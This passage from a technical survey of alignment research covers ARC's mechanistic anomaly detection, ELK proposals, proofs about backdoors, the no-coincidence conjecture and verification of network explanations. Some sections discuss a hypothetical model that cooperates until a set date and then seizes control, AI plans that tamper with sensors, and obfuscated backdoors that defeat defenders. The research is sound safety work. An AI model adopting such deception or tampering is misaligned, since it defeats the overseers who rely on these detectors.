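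Probes trained only on trusted examples did worse than chance on the stories, rating fake successes above real ones. So a detector trained on a small, clean dataset can learn a rule that ranks harder cases backwards. These techniques use probes and further training, not resampling, so the results show how hard the problem is but not how well a resampling detector would solve it.

### When the usual explanation still holds after the theft

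In a comment on the post about the diamond, Ramana Kumar objects that an explanation of the model's predictions is about circuits, not about diamonds. The circuits that make the diamond look stable may only resemble the human idea of an object staying the same. A robber might exploit the difference, and the usual explanation would still cover the prediction even though the diamond was gone.

paulfchristiano replies that such an explanation does no harm as long as some other partial explanation covers the trusted cases but not the theft, because that is enough to flag it. He knows of no concrete case in which every partial explanation covers both, and suspects that none exists. To make the objection concrete, someone would have to say what the robber did and how the same circuits could produce the footage. A model that simply fails to predict what the cameras will show worries him less, because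 more training can correct it.

Kumar also suggests that the proposal is true by definition, because if the model "knows" that the diamond is gone, the usual explanation is already ruled out. paulfchristiano disagrees because one can search for counterexamples, which would be models that carry out a complex plan to tamper with sensors while no explanation distinguishes this from normal operation. If ARC finds a workable definition of explanation, researchers can also test it on backdoors and real cases of tampering.

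His first reply works only if the trusted predictions depend on the diamond being there. In the background network, every explanation that covers the trusted pictures involves the background, so a wrong answer caused by a misleading background has the same explanation as the trusted answers. Adding pictures with misleading backgrounds to the trusted data would help, but then an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the shortcut anyway.

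### When something new is harmless

Another commenter, Vaniver, points out that people often want an AI system to do something for an unusual reason. A new cancer drug cannot cure patients in the usual way if no drug has cured them before. Similarly, if nobody tried to steal the diamond from the vault in the trusted cases, a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as tampering with the cameras, and the detector may flag both.

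paulfchristiano answers that the patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, namely being healthy, but may become healthy for any reason. To separate the two, ARC proposes using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and asking why the sensors agree.

Mark Xu, who developed the idea with paulfchristiano, gave a numerical example in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Suppose each sensor reports a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the reports were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in a quarter of the cases. Instead, both report a diamond in half of them, because a real diamond triggers both sensors. Any good explanation of this agreement must therefore include the diamond.

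Now consider two new cases:

- **The robber tampers with both sensors.** A partial explanation can include each act of tampering but leave out their combined effect, which was too rare in the trusted data to matter. It accounts for each report separately but not for both occurring together, so the detector flags the case.
- **The AI stops the robber in a new way.** To account for either report, an explanation must include the fact that the defence kept the diamond in place. The diamond then accounts for the agreement as well, and the case passes.

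ARC had mostly set this proposal aside until it could define explanation more clearly. One could try something similar without that definition by deleting parts of a plan and checking whether the predicted sensor readings still agree. With half of a tampering plan deleted, what remains may fool the camera but not the pressure plate, so the readings would disagree. Half of an honest defence usually fails to protect the diamond, and both sensors show that it is gone.

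Testing subsets of a plan's steps has its own problems. A plan with *n* steps has 2ⁿ subsets, which is too many to test if the plan is long. Hiring an accomplice to tamper with both sensors may be a single step, in which case no subset tampers with only one sensor. An honest plan can also fail the test. If it protects both sensors from a robber who wants to tamper with them, deleting half of its steps may leave one sensor unprotected, and the readings will disagree.

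Researchers also haven't agreed on how to distinguish a new mechanism from a new use of an old one. Xu hopes a network that learned to add small numbers would pass when it applies the same method to larger ones. But he concedes that a detector may raise a false alarm just because the year is 2024 and every trusted example came from before 2023.

### A model that always checks whether to deceive

The last objection concerns a model that behaves well only while it has to. In Filan's example, the model checks the date every day and plans to cooperate until day 50, then seize control. Training ends before day 50. When the model seizes control, it is following the same plan as before, so the mechanism may not look unusual.

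Xu replies that an explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the result of the check, which was always "not yet". On day 50 the result is different, so the explanation no longer applies. paulfchristiano makes the same point about a model that repeatedly considers whether to tell the truth. On the trusted data the model always decides to tell the truth, so a partial explanation can replace the outcome of each decision with that average and still explain everything the model did there. The same explanation can't account for a new answer in which the model decides to lie.

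The detector would resample the activation for the decision from a trusted input, and the model's answer would change. This works if the decision was constant in the trusted data and has an identifiable place in the network. If the model had already told a few small, unnoticed lies in training, the decision was not constant, and the partial explanation can omit the lies only if they were rarer than ε. The result also depends on how detailed the explanation is. "The model does whatever serves its goals" covers both the cooperation and the betrayal, so a detector using an explanation this coarse would never raise an alarm.

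Flagging every value that was constant in training would produce many false alarms in a changing world. Xu therefore separates out the case where new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If some behaviour never appears in a million trusted inputs, it probably occurs in at most about one in a million new ones, so the detector can flag everything new and still raise few false alarms. More trusted data lowers the rate. This guarantee doesn't extend to inputs from a different distribution, where the detector has to rely on something like the two-sensor proposal. Even then, it needs an efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart, which the next section considers.

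## Is the intended function cheaper to verify than one that only fits the training data?

A function can be measured in at least three ways: by the length of its shortest description in bits, by the computation it takes to produce one answer, and by the work it takes to verify a claim about it, such as the claim that its answers are correct. If the intended function reliably scored lower on any of these measures than one that only fits the training data, designers could use that measure to select it, or to recognise it after training.

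Programs for the same task can differ widely in length, running time and how hard they are to verify. For example, a program might decide whether a number is prime, meaning that it is larger than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself. One such program tries every smaller number as a divisor. It is short and plainly correct because it follows the definition, but in practice it would never finish on a number with hundreds of digits. Another program looks the number up in a stored list of primes. It answers quickly, but the list is long and somebody has to check every entry.

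### Description cost favours the wrong function

In 2021 Christiano described a model that is given video of the recent past and answers questions about what happens next. People supply the answers used in training. He compares the two functions from the example of rain and wet pavements. Both contain the same world model, which takes N bits to describe, perhaps a trillion. They differ in the "head", the last part of the network, which turns the contents of the world model into an answer. The honest head outputs the facts, while the human-predicting head outputs what people would conclude.

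Christiano supposes that the honest head takes 10,000 bits to specify, because it has to include rules for what words mean, and that the human-predicting head takes only 1,000. The world model already contains people who know the language, so the human-predicting head only has to point to what they write down. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a function, the human-predicting head starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely.

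His repair is to recover the cost of the honest head somewhere else. Imagine building the network in two stages. The first stage fixes both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest at random, and starts again until the two heads agree on every training question. Most random descriptions of people would have them using words wrongly, so agreement is rare. If only one completion in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ passes, requiring agreement does the work of 10,000 bits of description. (In the same way, picking one of 1,024 completions takes 10 bits, but it takes none if only one of them meets a stated requirement.)

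| Network | World model | Heads | Saved by requiring agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-predicting head only | N | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest head only | N | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads | N | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

This only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano adds training questions that people get wrong at first but answer correctly after a more careful process, perhaps with help from AI. A head that predicts people's first answers now makes mistakes in training. A head that predicts the careful process might take 2,000 bits, for a total of N + 2,000, so the network with the honest head would need 1,000 fewer bits. Christiano chose the figures for illustration and thought it fairly unlikely that the details would hold up.

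Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with him, found many problems with it. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) describes the one he considers probably the most fatal. A rival network can leave its entire world model to the second stage and require that model to predict one part of every training input from the other part. This requirement is short to state, but very few world models meet it, so it saves an enormous number of bits. The honest network can add the same requirement, but a world model that predicts the data this well must already describe human language well, so also requiring the heads to agree rules out few additional models. If agreement now saves 2,000 bits instead of 10,000, the honest network needs 8,000 more bits than its rival.

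Hubinger tried requiring the heads to agree on all possible inputs, so that the requirement would carry no information about the training data. But people cannot understand every possible situation, so the heads should have to agree only where a person would understand the question. This creates a problem he calls "humans with rocks for brains": if the second stage fills in a person who understands nothing, the heads never have to agree. The requirement then rules out too little to make up for the extra bits needed to specify the honest head. Another attack simplifies the world. For example, if the people in the world model never choose to live for a million years, the network saves the bits needed to describe how such people behave.

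Hubinger thinks the first attack essentially defeats the original proposal, and the unthinking human essentially defeats the revised one. He suggests requiring agreement only on basic facts, if someone can define those without referring to a person's understanding. In each attack, a network meets the requirement for a reason Christiano did not intend, which is the problem the requirement was supposed to solve.

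### Running cost is no better a guide

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals for getting honest answers from a model, repeatedly considers cases where a function that predicts human judgement is both simpler and faster than the intended one, which reports facts from the world model. Those facts may take a lot of work to translate, while a rough prediction of human judgement may be quick, even though simulating a person who watches a video and thinks about it sounds slow. Predicting people could become very slow if they had a great deal of AI help, but the Alignment Research Center says that relying on this would require a new argument.

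A function with a short description can also take a long time to run. Training that favoured short descriptions could in principle arrive at Christiano's two-stage method by itself and store only the result of the first stage. The network would then have to search for a matching world model every time it answered a question. Christiano would rather do this search during training.

### Why a local reason makes checking cheap

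Verification effort looks more promising because of the local reasons described in the first section. Suppose a network has 30 inputs, each 0 or 1, and its intended function is the majority of the first three. Trying every input would take about a billion runs (2³⁰). But if the graph shows that the output depends only on the first three inputs, 2³ = 8 cases are enough.

This also works when the rest of the network is connected to the output. Suppose one more component feeds the output and its value is always 0 or 1. The checker can try both values in each of the 8 cases without knowing how the component works. If the output is right in all 16 combinations, it is right whatever the other 27 inputs are. A resampling test of the component checks the same claim by experiment, but only on the combinations it happens to draw.

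Suppose a shortcut network outputs its fourth input, which equals the majority of the first three throughout the training data. The checker can use the graph and two cases to show that the output equals the fourth input. But as with the background network in the first section, nothing in the network makes that input match the right answer, so the checker also has to examine the data or the process that produced them.

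The network that computes the majority doesn't need this extra check. This is the best case for using the amount of work verification takes, because the shortcut is correct only when an additional fact holds. Establishing that fact takes work, and the shortcut fails on exactly the inputs where it is false.

### What the argument leaves out

The shortcut network is also local and easy to check. Confirming that its output equals the fourth input takes two cases, while confirming that the other network computes a majority takes eight. A training method that rewarded networks only for behaviour that is easy to verify would therefore select the shortcut. The method has to reward networks whose correctness is easy to verify, which requires a specification of what counts as correct.

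If the designers had a complete specification, they would hardly need to compare how much work each function takes to verify. They could run the shortcut network on an input whose fourth bit conflicts with the majority and see that the answer is wrong. The comparison is most useful when they can state relationships that correct answers should satisfy but not the answers themselves. In Christiano's example, a person who doesn't know whether it rained still expects the answers about rain and wet pavements to be consistent.

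Even the honest head may lack a precise specification. A commenter on Hubinger's post points out that answering a question involves deciding what is true and then deciding which true things to say. Although "How many chairs are in this room?" has one right answer, "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many honest ones, and choosing among them depends on what the asker wants.

An intended function may also depend on every input. Suppose the network should output 1 when an odd number of its 30 inputs are 1. Changing any single input changes the answer, so the checker cannot ignore any of them. Checking may still take little work if the network computes the answer through a chain of 29 components, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The checker can test each component on its four possible input pairs, for 116 cases in total, and the result for the whole chain follows.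 Another network might compute the same function in a way that nobody can break into simple steps. The work needed for verification therefore depends on the function, how the network computes it, and which arguments the checker knows.

Several entrants for ARC's prizes proposed rewarding locality directly, by limiting how many of the world model's activations the head can use. They hoped that this would favour the honest head. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample to each version:

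- **The head chooses which activations to use.** Sometimes fewer activations are enough to determine what a person will believe than to determine what is true.
- **The head always uses the same few activations for a given question.** The world model may store facts in an unpredictable order, so no fixed set of activations contains the answer.
- **Training hides a random selection of activations.** If predicting the person takes far fewer activations, almost any selection that allows honest answers also allows human-predicting ones.

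Another proposal resembles an interchange intervention. The experimenter makes the smallest change to the activations that reverses the head's answer to one question, reruns the later steps, and asks a person whether the other answers still make sense. ARC's counterexample is a head that normally predicts what a person would answer but also depends on one "signal" activation. When the signal has an unusual value, the head decodes it into an imaginary situation and predicts what a person would say about that situation, so its answers are fully consistent with each other. As with the misleading subspaces described earlier, the test activates a route that ordinary inputs do not use.

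### Two reasons for passing a primality test

In Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looks for a behaviour with two different causes that are as hard as possible to tell apart. His best example is the Fermat primality test. If *n* is prime, then dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves the same remainder as dividing *a* by *n*, for every whole number *a*. The test picks a random *a* smaller than *n*, calculates the remainder when *aⁿ* is divided by *n*, and passes *n* if the result is *a*. Repeated squaring makes this fast, so a 300-digit number takes at most about 2,000 multiplications.

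The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 is not prime, but it passes for every *a*. The reason is that 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

Because the factor 11 is prime, *a*¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11, unless 11 divides *a*. So *a*⁵⁶⁰, which is (*a*¹⁰)⁵⁶, also leaves 1, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If 11 does divide *a*, both remainders are 0. The same reasoning works for 3 and 17, so all three primes divide *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a*, and so does their product, 561.

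Composite numbers that pass for every *a* are called Carmichael numbers. A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself, while a Carmichael number passes because of a coincidence among several smaller factors. Below a billion there are 646 Carmichael numbers and about 51 million primes, so passing the Fermat test is an excellent proxy for being prime on randomly chosen numbers.

The Fermat test is a bad primality test when someone searches for a number that must also have another property. Suppose a user wants a prime above 3 that is also a multiple of 3. No such prime exists, but a search that relies on the Fermat test will return 561. Christiano worries that a planner searching for actions with good predicted results could similarly find actions that tamper with the sensors, as in the diamond example.

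The Miller–Rabin test exposes 561. It uses the fact that if *n* is prime and *x*² leaves remainder 1, then *x* must leave remainder 1 or *n* − 1. This is because *n* divides *x*² − 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. The test starts with the exponent *n* − 1 and keeps halving it for as long as the remainder is 1. With *a* = 2 and *n* = 561:

| Power of 2 | Remainder when divided by 561 |
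|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

Squaring 67 gives 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 cannot be prime. The result also gives two factors of 561, because 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with it and 67 + 1 = 68 shares the factor 17. For the prime 13, 2¹² leaves remainder 1 and 2⁶ leaves 12, which is *n* − 1, as the rule requires.

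The example supports half of the argument from local reasons. The Fermat test is reliable only if Carmichael numbers rarely come up in the data, whereas Miller–Rabin is reliable wherever the number came from. Any odd composite number fails Miller–Rabin for at least three quarters of the possible values of *a*, so its chance of passing 20 random trials is less than one in a trillion. But the intended function is not obviously easier to verify, because the remainders depend on every digit of *n* and the guarantee rests on a theorem that is harder to prove than the one behind the Fermat test.

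### Can one always tell two mechanisms apart?

Someone who has only the Fermat test may not be able to find a good test for primes, even though one exists. Mathematicians were in that position until the 1970s. Christiano would like an automatic method that turns the Fermat test into a stronger one without using any facts about numbers, for example by marking parts of the calculation and randomising them. He sees no obvious way to do this, but says that success would make him meaningfully more optimistic about other cases.

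He puts the chance at about 20% that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. In its favour, he knows of no behaviour that has two clearly distinct causes and no known efficient way to tell them apart. He considers this weak evidence, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough for other people to look for counterexamples. A statement about all circuits would also have consequences across mathematics, which makes it less likely to be true. Some calculations also reveal that a hidden structure exists without showing what it is. For example, the determinant, a number calculated from a table of numbers, can reveal that the members of two groups can be paired up without showing who goes with whom.

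If the principle is false, mechanistic anomaly detection cannot work in every case. Neither can training a model to report tampering, because training cannot find an efficient method that doesn't exist. Interpretability would run into the same obstacle. The Alignment Research Center lists some fallbacks, each of which relies on something specific to tampering:

- Make the sensors so robust that fooling them is harder than doing the real task.
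- Make them hard to fool by accident, and then look for signs that a system is trying to fool them.
- Define what it means for a system to "know" that it is tampering, and check that the systems in use understand their situation well enough for this to apply.

Distinguishing two causes is also a separate problem from explaining either one. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* suggests that if an explanation needed no more parameters than the model, training could search for the model and its explanation at the same time. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, shows why this may fail. Its rules take about 200 bits to describe, but explaining a regularity in the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. The post argues that such a pattern matters only if it arises often, so a search that uses as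 much computation as the simulation should also find it. The post reports no strong argument that either distinguishing or explaining is always feasible, and no compelling counterexample.

### Proofs about backdoors

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves results in both directions for a simpler problem. An attacker chooses a function, receives a random input as the trigger, and then changes the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but almost nowhere else. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

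The defender can win cheaply if the functions are decision trees of moderate size and the inputs are uniformly random. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The defence looks only at how many questions the tree asked. Suppose both trees have at most 1,000 leaves and disagree on at most one input in a billion:

1. A leaf that takes *d* questions to reach covers a share 1/2ᵈ of all inputs. If the trigger takes *d* questions in the original tree and *d*\* in the altered one, the trees disagree on at least a share 1/2^(*d* + *d*\*) of inputs. So *d* + *d*\* must be at least 30.
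2. In the original tree, leaves that take 15 or more questions cover at most 1,000/2¹⁵ of the inputs, or about 3%. With a probability of about 97%, therefore, *d* is at most 14 and *d*\* is at least 16.
3. A random input takes 16 or more questions in at most 1,000/2¹⁶ of cases, or about 1.5%.

Flagging every input that takes at least 16 questions catches about 97% of triggers with few false alarms. The defender runs the tree once and does not need to learn what the function does on other inputs.

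Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists for circuits in general, given certain cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can obfuscate the altered circuit by rewriting it so that its internal steps reveal nothing useful. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but consider it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in a looser sense.

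Even a simple formula can defeat a check that looks at one step at a time. Thomas Read constructed a formula on *n* input bits that matches "the last two bits are both 1" on every input except one, the trigger, which has 1 everywhere except in the last place. With 30 bits, that is one input in about a billion. Yet on random inputs, every step in the formula receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single step. In an equivalent formula, one part checks whether the first 29 bits are all 1, which makes the trigger easy to see. The effort needed to recognise a mechanism can therefore depend on rewriting the graph. Causal scrubbing also allows such rewriting but provides no automatic way to do it.

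### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* also offers a more precise conjecture about whether surprising behaviour always has a reason that someone can check. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always happens for a reason.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3*n* bits into a different string of the same length. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, just over a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. About 1,024 matches are therefore expected by chance, and the probability of none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. But a circuit that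 flips every bit has property P, because it turns the final 0 of each such input into a 1.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, which one can think of as a proposed reason why the circuit has property P. For every circuit with P, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. If the program had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Allowing some mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker and, in ARC's view, plausible.

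Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, reports that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, cautions that the principle does not imply that every coincidence has a reason. If 10 bits can specify any of about 1,000 possibilities, each with a 1% chance of occurring, around 10 should occur for no reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

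ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes it as at least part of the basis for ARC's belief in its overall plan. But the conjecture would not settle whether a network is right for the intended reason. It implies that suitable advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. The checking program may also accept some circuits that lack property P. And if two circuits have property P for different reasons, the conjecture does not require the program to distinguish them.

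*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that nobody has turned the idea of detecting answers that are right "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly paused work on this idea while it tries to understand why models perform well. To get around obfuscation, ARC hopes to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, because finding that structure from the finished network alone may take too much computation.

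## How much does it cost to verify a claim about a network?

The developers of causal scrubbing guessed that no efficient algorithm can check explanations of networks and always reject the false ones, because the problem is probably NP-hard (at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case). They offered no proof, but later work has established how hard some closely related problems are.

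### Finding and checking circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a separate component. One problem they studied is deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the network's output by itself.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on one given input is NP-complete. This is hard, although a proposed circuit is easy to check by running it and comparing its output with the network's. Finding a circuit that matches on every possible input belongs to a class that complexity theorists believe is harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit may require comparing outputs on an enormous number of inputs. Both problems stay hard for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds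 of efficient approximation.

Patching is no easier, since it is NP-hard to find a small set of neurons whose activations, copied from one input into runs on several others, always produce the first input's output. Checking for redundancy is also hard. It requires testing whether the network's answer stays the same when any group of up to *k* neurons is removed from a chosen set. This is feasible when the set is small, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the set's size, the same difficulty that self-repair creates for ablation.

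An easier goal is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. Suppose an experimenter removes 1,000 neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The full network works and the empty one does not, so the behaviour must break at some step. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a step in about ten tests. The circuit just before that step meets the goal but may still contain many useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that fast search methods such as ACDC succeed at roughly this task, which would explain why their circuits are often neither minimal nor faithful on new inputs.

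*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a search that stops too early. A network's output is the XOR of several components, including three whose values are *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, so the three together output *x*₂, which is the right answer. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so a search that removes components one at a time stops with all three. Removing both copies of *x*₁ at once leaves a single component that still outputs *x*₂.

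These hardness results apply to the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues used a neural network verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a continuous region. To compare a circuit with the full network, they joined the two into one larger network and used the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. They searched for circuits in small image classifiers, once by testing sample images and once by requiring a proof that covered every small change to those images.

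| Images | Circuits from sampling that passed the stricter test | Time, sampling | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the circuits from the second search passed, by construction, and were only slightly larger. On MNIST they had about 16 neurons, compared with about 13 for the circuits from sampling.

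A second guarantee is closer to a resampling test. It requires the circuit's output on a fixed image to stay nearly the same whatever activations the rest of the network takes from a continuous range of source images. Depending on the dataset, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this condition. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

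### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

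Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the model's parameters and a mathematical argument that this number cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check combinations of three numbers ("cubic") | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
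| Check combinations of two numbers ("sub-cubic") | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without a correction described below | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

Gross and colleagues first worked out the mechanism. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each step up in number multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output hardly matter.

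The cubic proof relies on the way the head averages. If the model is right whenever the input contains only the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on inputs that mix several others, because their combined effect is a weighted average of their separate effects. The proof therefore has to check at most 64³ combinations, or about 262,000. It assumes the worst order for each combination, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters.

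The sub-cubic proofs go further by assuming the worst about whole components. For example, instead of checking the direct path for every pair of largest and last numbers, the program finds the most harmful contribution that any last number could make, and uses it in every case. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It resembles resample ablation, except that the replacement is the most damaging value and not a random one. The difference shows up in the three networks from the first section when component B, which reads the background, is replaced:

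| Network | B takes a random value | B takes the worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% |
| Background | 50% | 0% |
| Conjunction | 75% | 50% |

The last column equals each network's accuracy on pictures whose shape and background conflict, so the network's overall accuracy is at least this high however often the two conflict. The middle column is an average over one particular mixture of conflicting and matching pictures.

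Assuming the worst separately for each component can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one component contributes −10*y* and another contributes 10*y* + *z*, where *y* and *z* are each 0 or 1. The total is *z*, which is never below 0. But the first component's minimum is −10, when *y* is 1, and the second's is 0, when *y* and *z* are both 0. Adding these minimums gives −10, which is too low because *y* can't be 1 and 0 at the same time.

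The correction moves the second component's average over *z*, which is 10*y* + ½, into the first. The first component is then always ½ and the remainder, *z* − ½, is never below −½, so the bound is exactly 0. This works when a component varies a lot with one quantity and little with another, and it requires knowing which quantity is which. In the transformers, the correction raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

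Across 102 kinds of proof, the shorter ones generally left fewer of the model's parameters unexplained. The accuracy of the explanation also mattered. Proofs that treated attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to gave tighter bounds on models for which this was closer to true.

### Errors with no known structure

Every simplification leaves an error, and a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. If 100 independent errors each have a typical size of 0.01, their sum is usually around 0.1, but a proof based only on their sizes has to allow for a sum of 1.

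This undermined the attempt to shorten the proofs further. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of parameters). Replacing the product with a simple approximation caused only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would have taken less computation, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up. If so, even a perfect understanding of the meaningful parts of a large network would not give a short proof.

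### Modular addition and group operations

Gross and colleagues' transformers had no MLP layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the MLP layer of a network that adds *a* and *b* and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but had confirmed their description only by trying every input.

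Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the total for a possible answer *c* is close to

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs once around the circle, *k* is one of a few frequencies, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct remainder.

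A standard argument about rectangles then gives an upper bound on the layer's error after one pass through its 512 neurons, without running any of the 3,481 input pairs. The bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. The bound is loose because the errors from neighbouring rectangles that are too wide and too narrow partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues do not know how to account for this with little computation. Of 151 networks trained in the same way, 100 had neurons that matched the explanation's frequencies cleanly.

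Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to choose between explanations. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier groups of researchers had studied such networks and described different algorithms. Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that includes findings from both, and turned each explanation into a program that:

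1. builds an idealised network from the explanation;
2. calculates how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network;
3. limits how much the real network can differ from it, and so finds the inputs on which the lead must survive.

The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to try every input. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This shows that those explanations were incomplete, or at least that nobody has found a good way to use them, but not that they were false.

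The program's guarantee must be valid even if the explanation is wrong. A false explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, so the guaranteed accuracy is low. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, a false explanation can raise the score above the network's real performance, as in the guessing game with the hashed numbers.

### Surprise accounting

ARC supported Gross and colleagues' work but concluded from it that proofs about large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. Its alternative is to assume that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. It produced one for the model that finds the largest number, approximating the errors instead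 of assuming the worst. The resulting estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

A heuristic explanation has no proof length, so ARC needed another measure of its quality. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes adding two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

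The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, or how often something in it just happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs True for all 256 input combinations.

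| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is as likely to be False as True, so each of the 256 cases counts as 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs True three quarters of the time, which reduces this to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per case. Noticing that the gate is an OR, not an AND, takes 1 bit.

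The explanation describes the NOT gates by comparing 15 pairs of gate inputs, one from each half, at 1 bit per pair. In eight pairs only one input has a NOT gate, and in the other seven either both do or neither does. This pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of True to 78.125%. By itself, that improvement hardly justifies the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern. But together with the seven pairs of AND and OR gates, the pattern shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always True and nothing remains to be explained.

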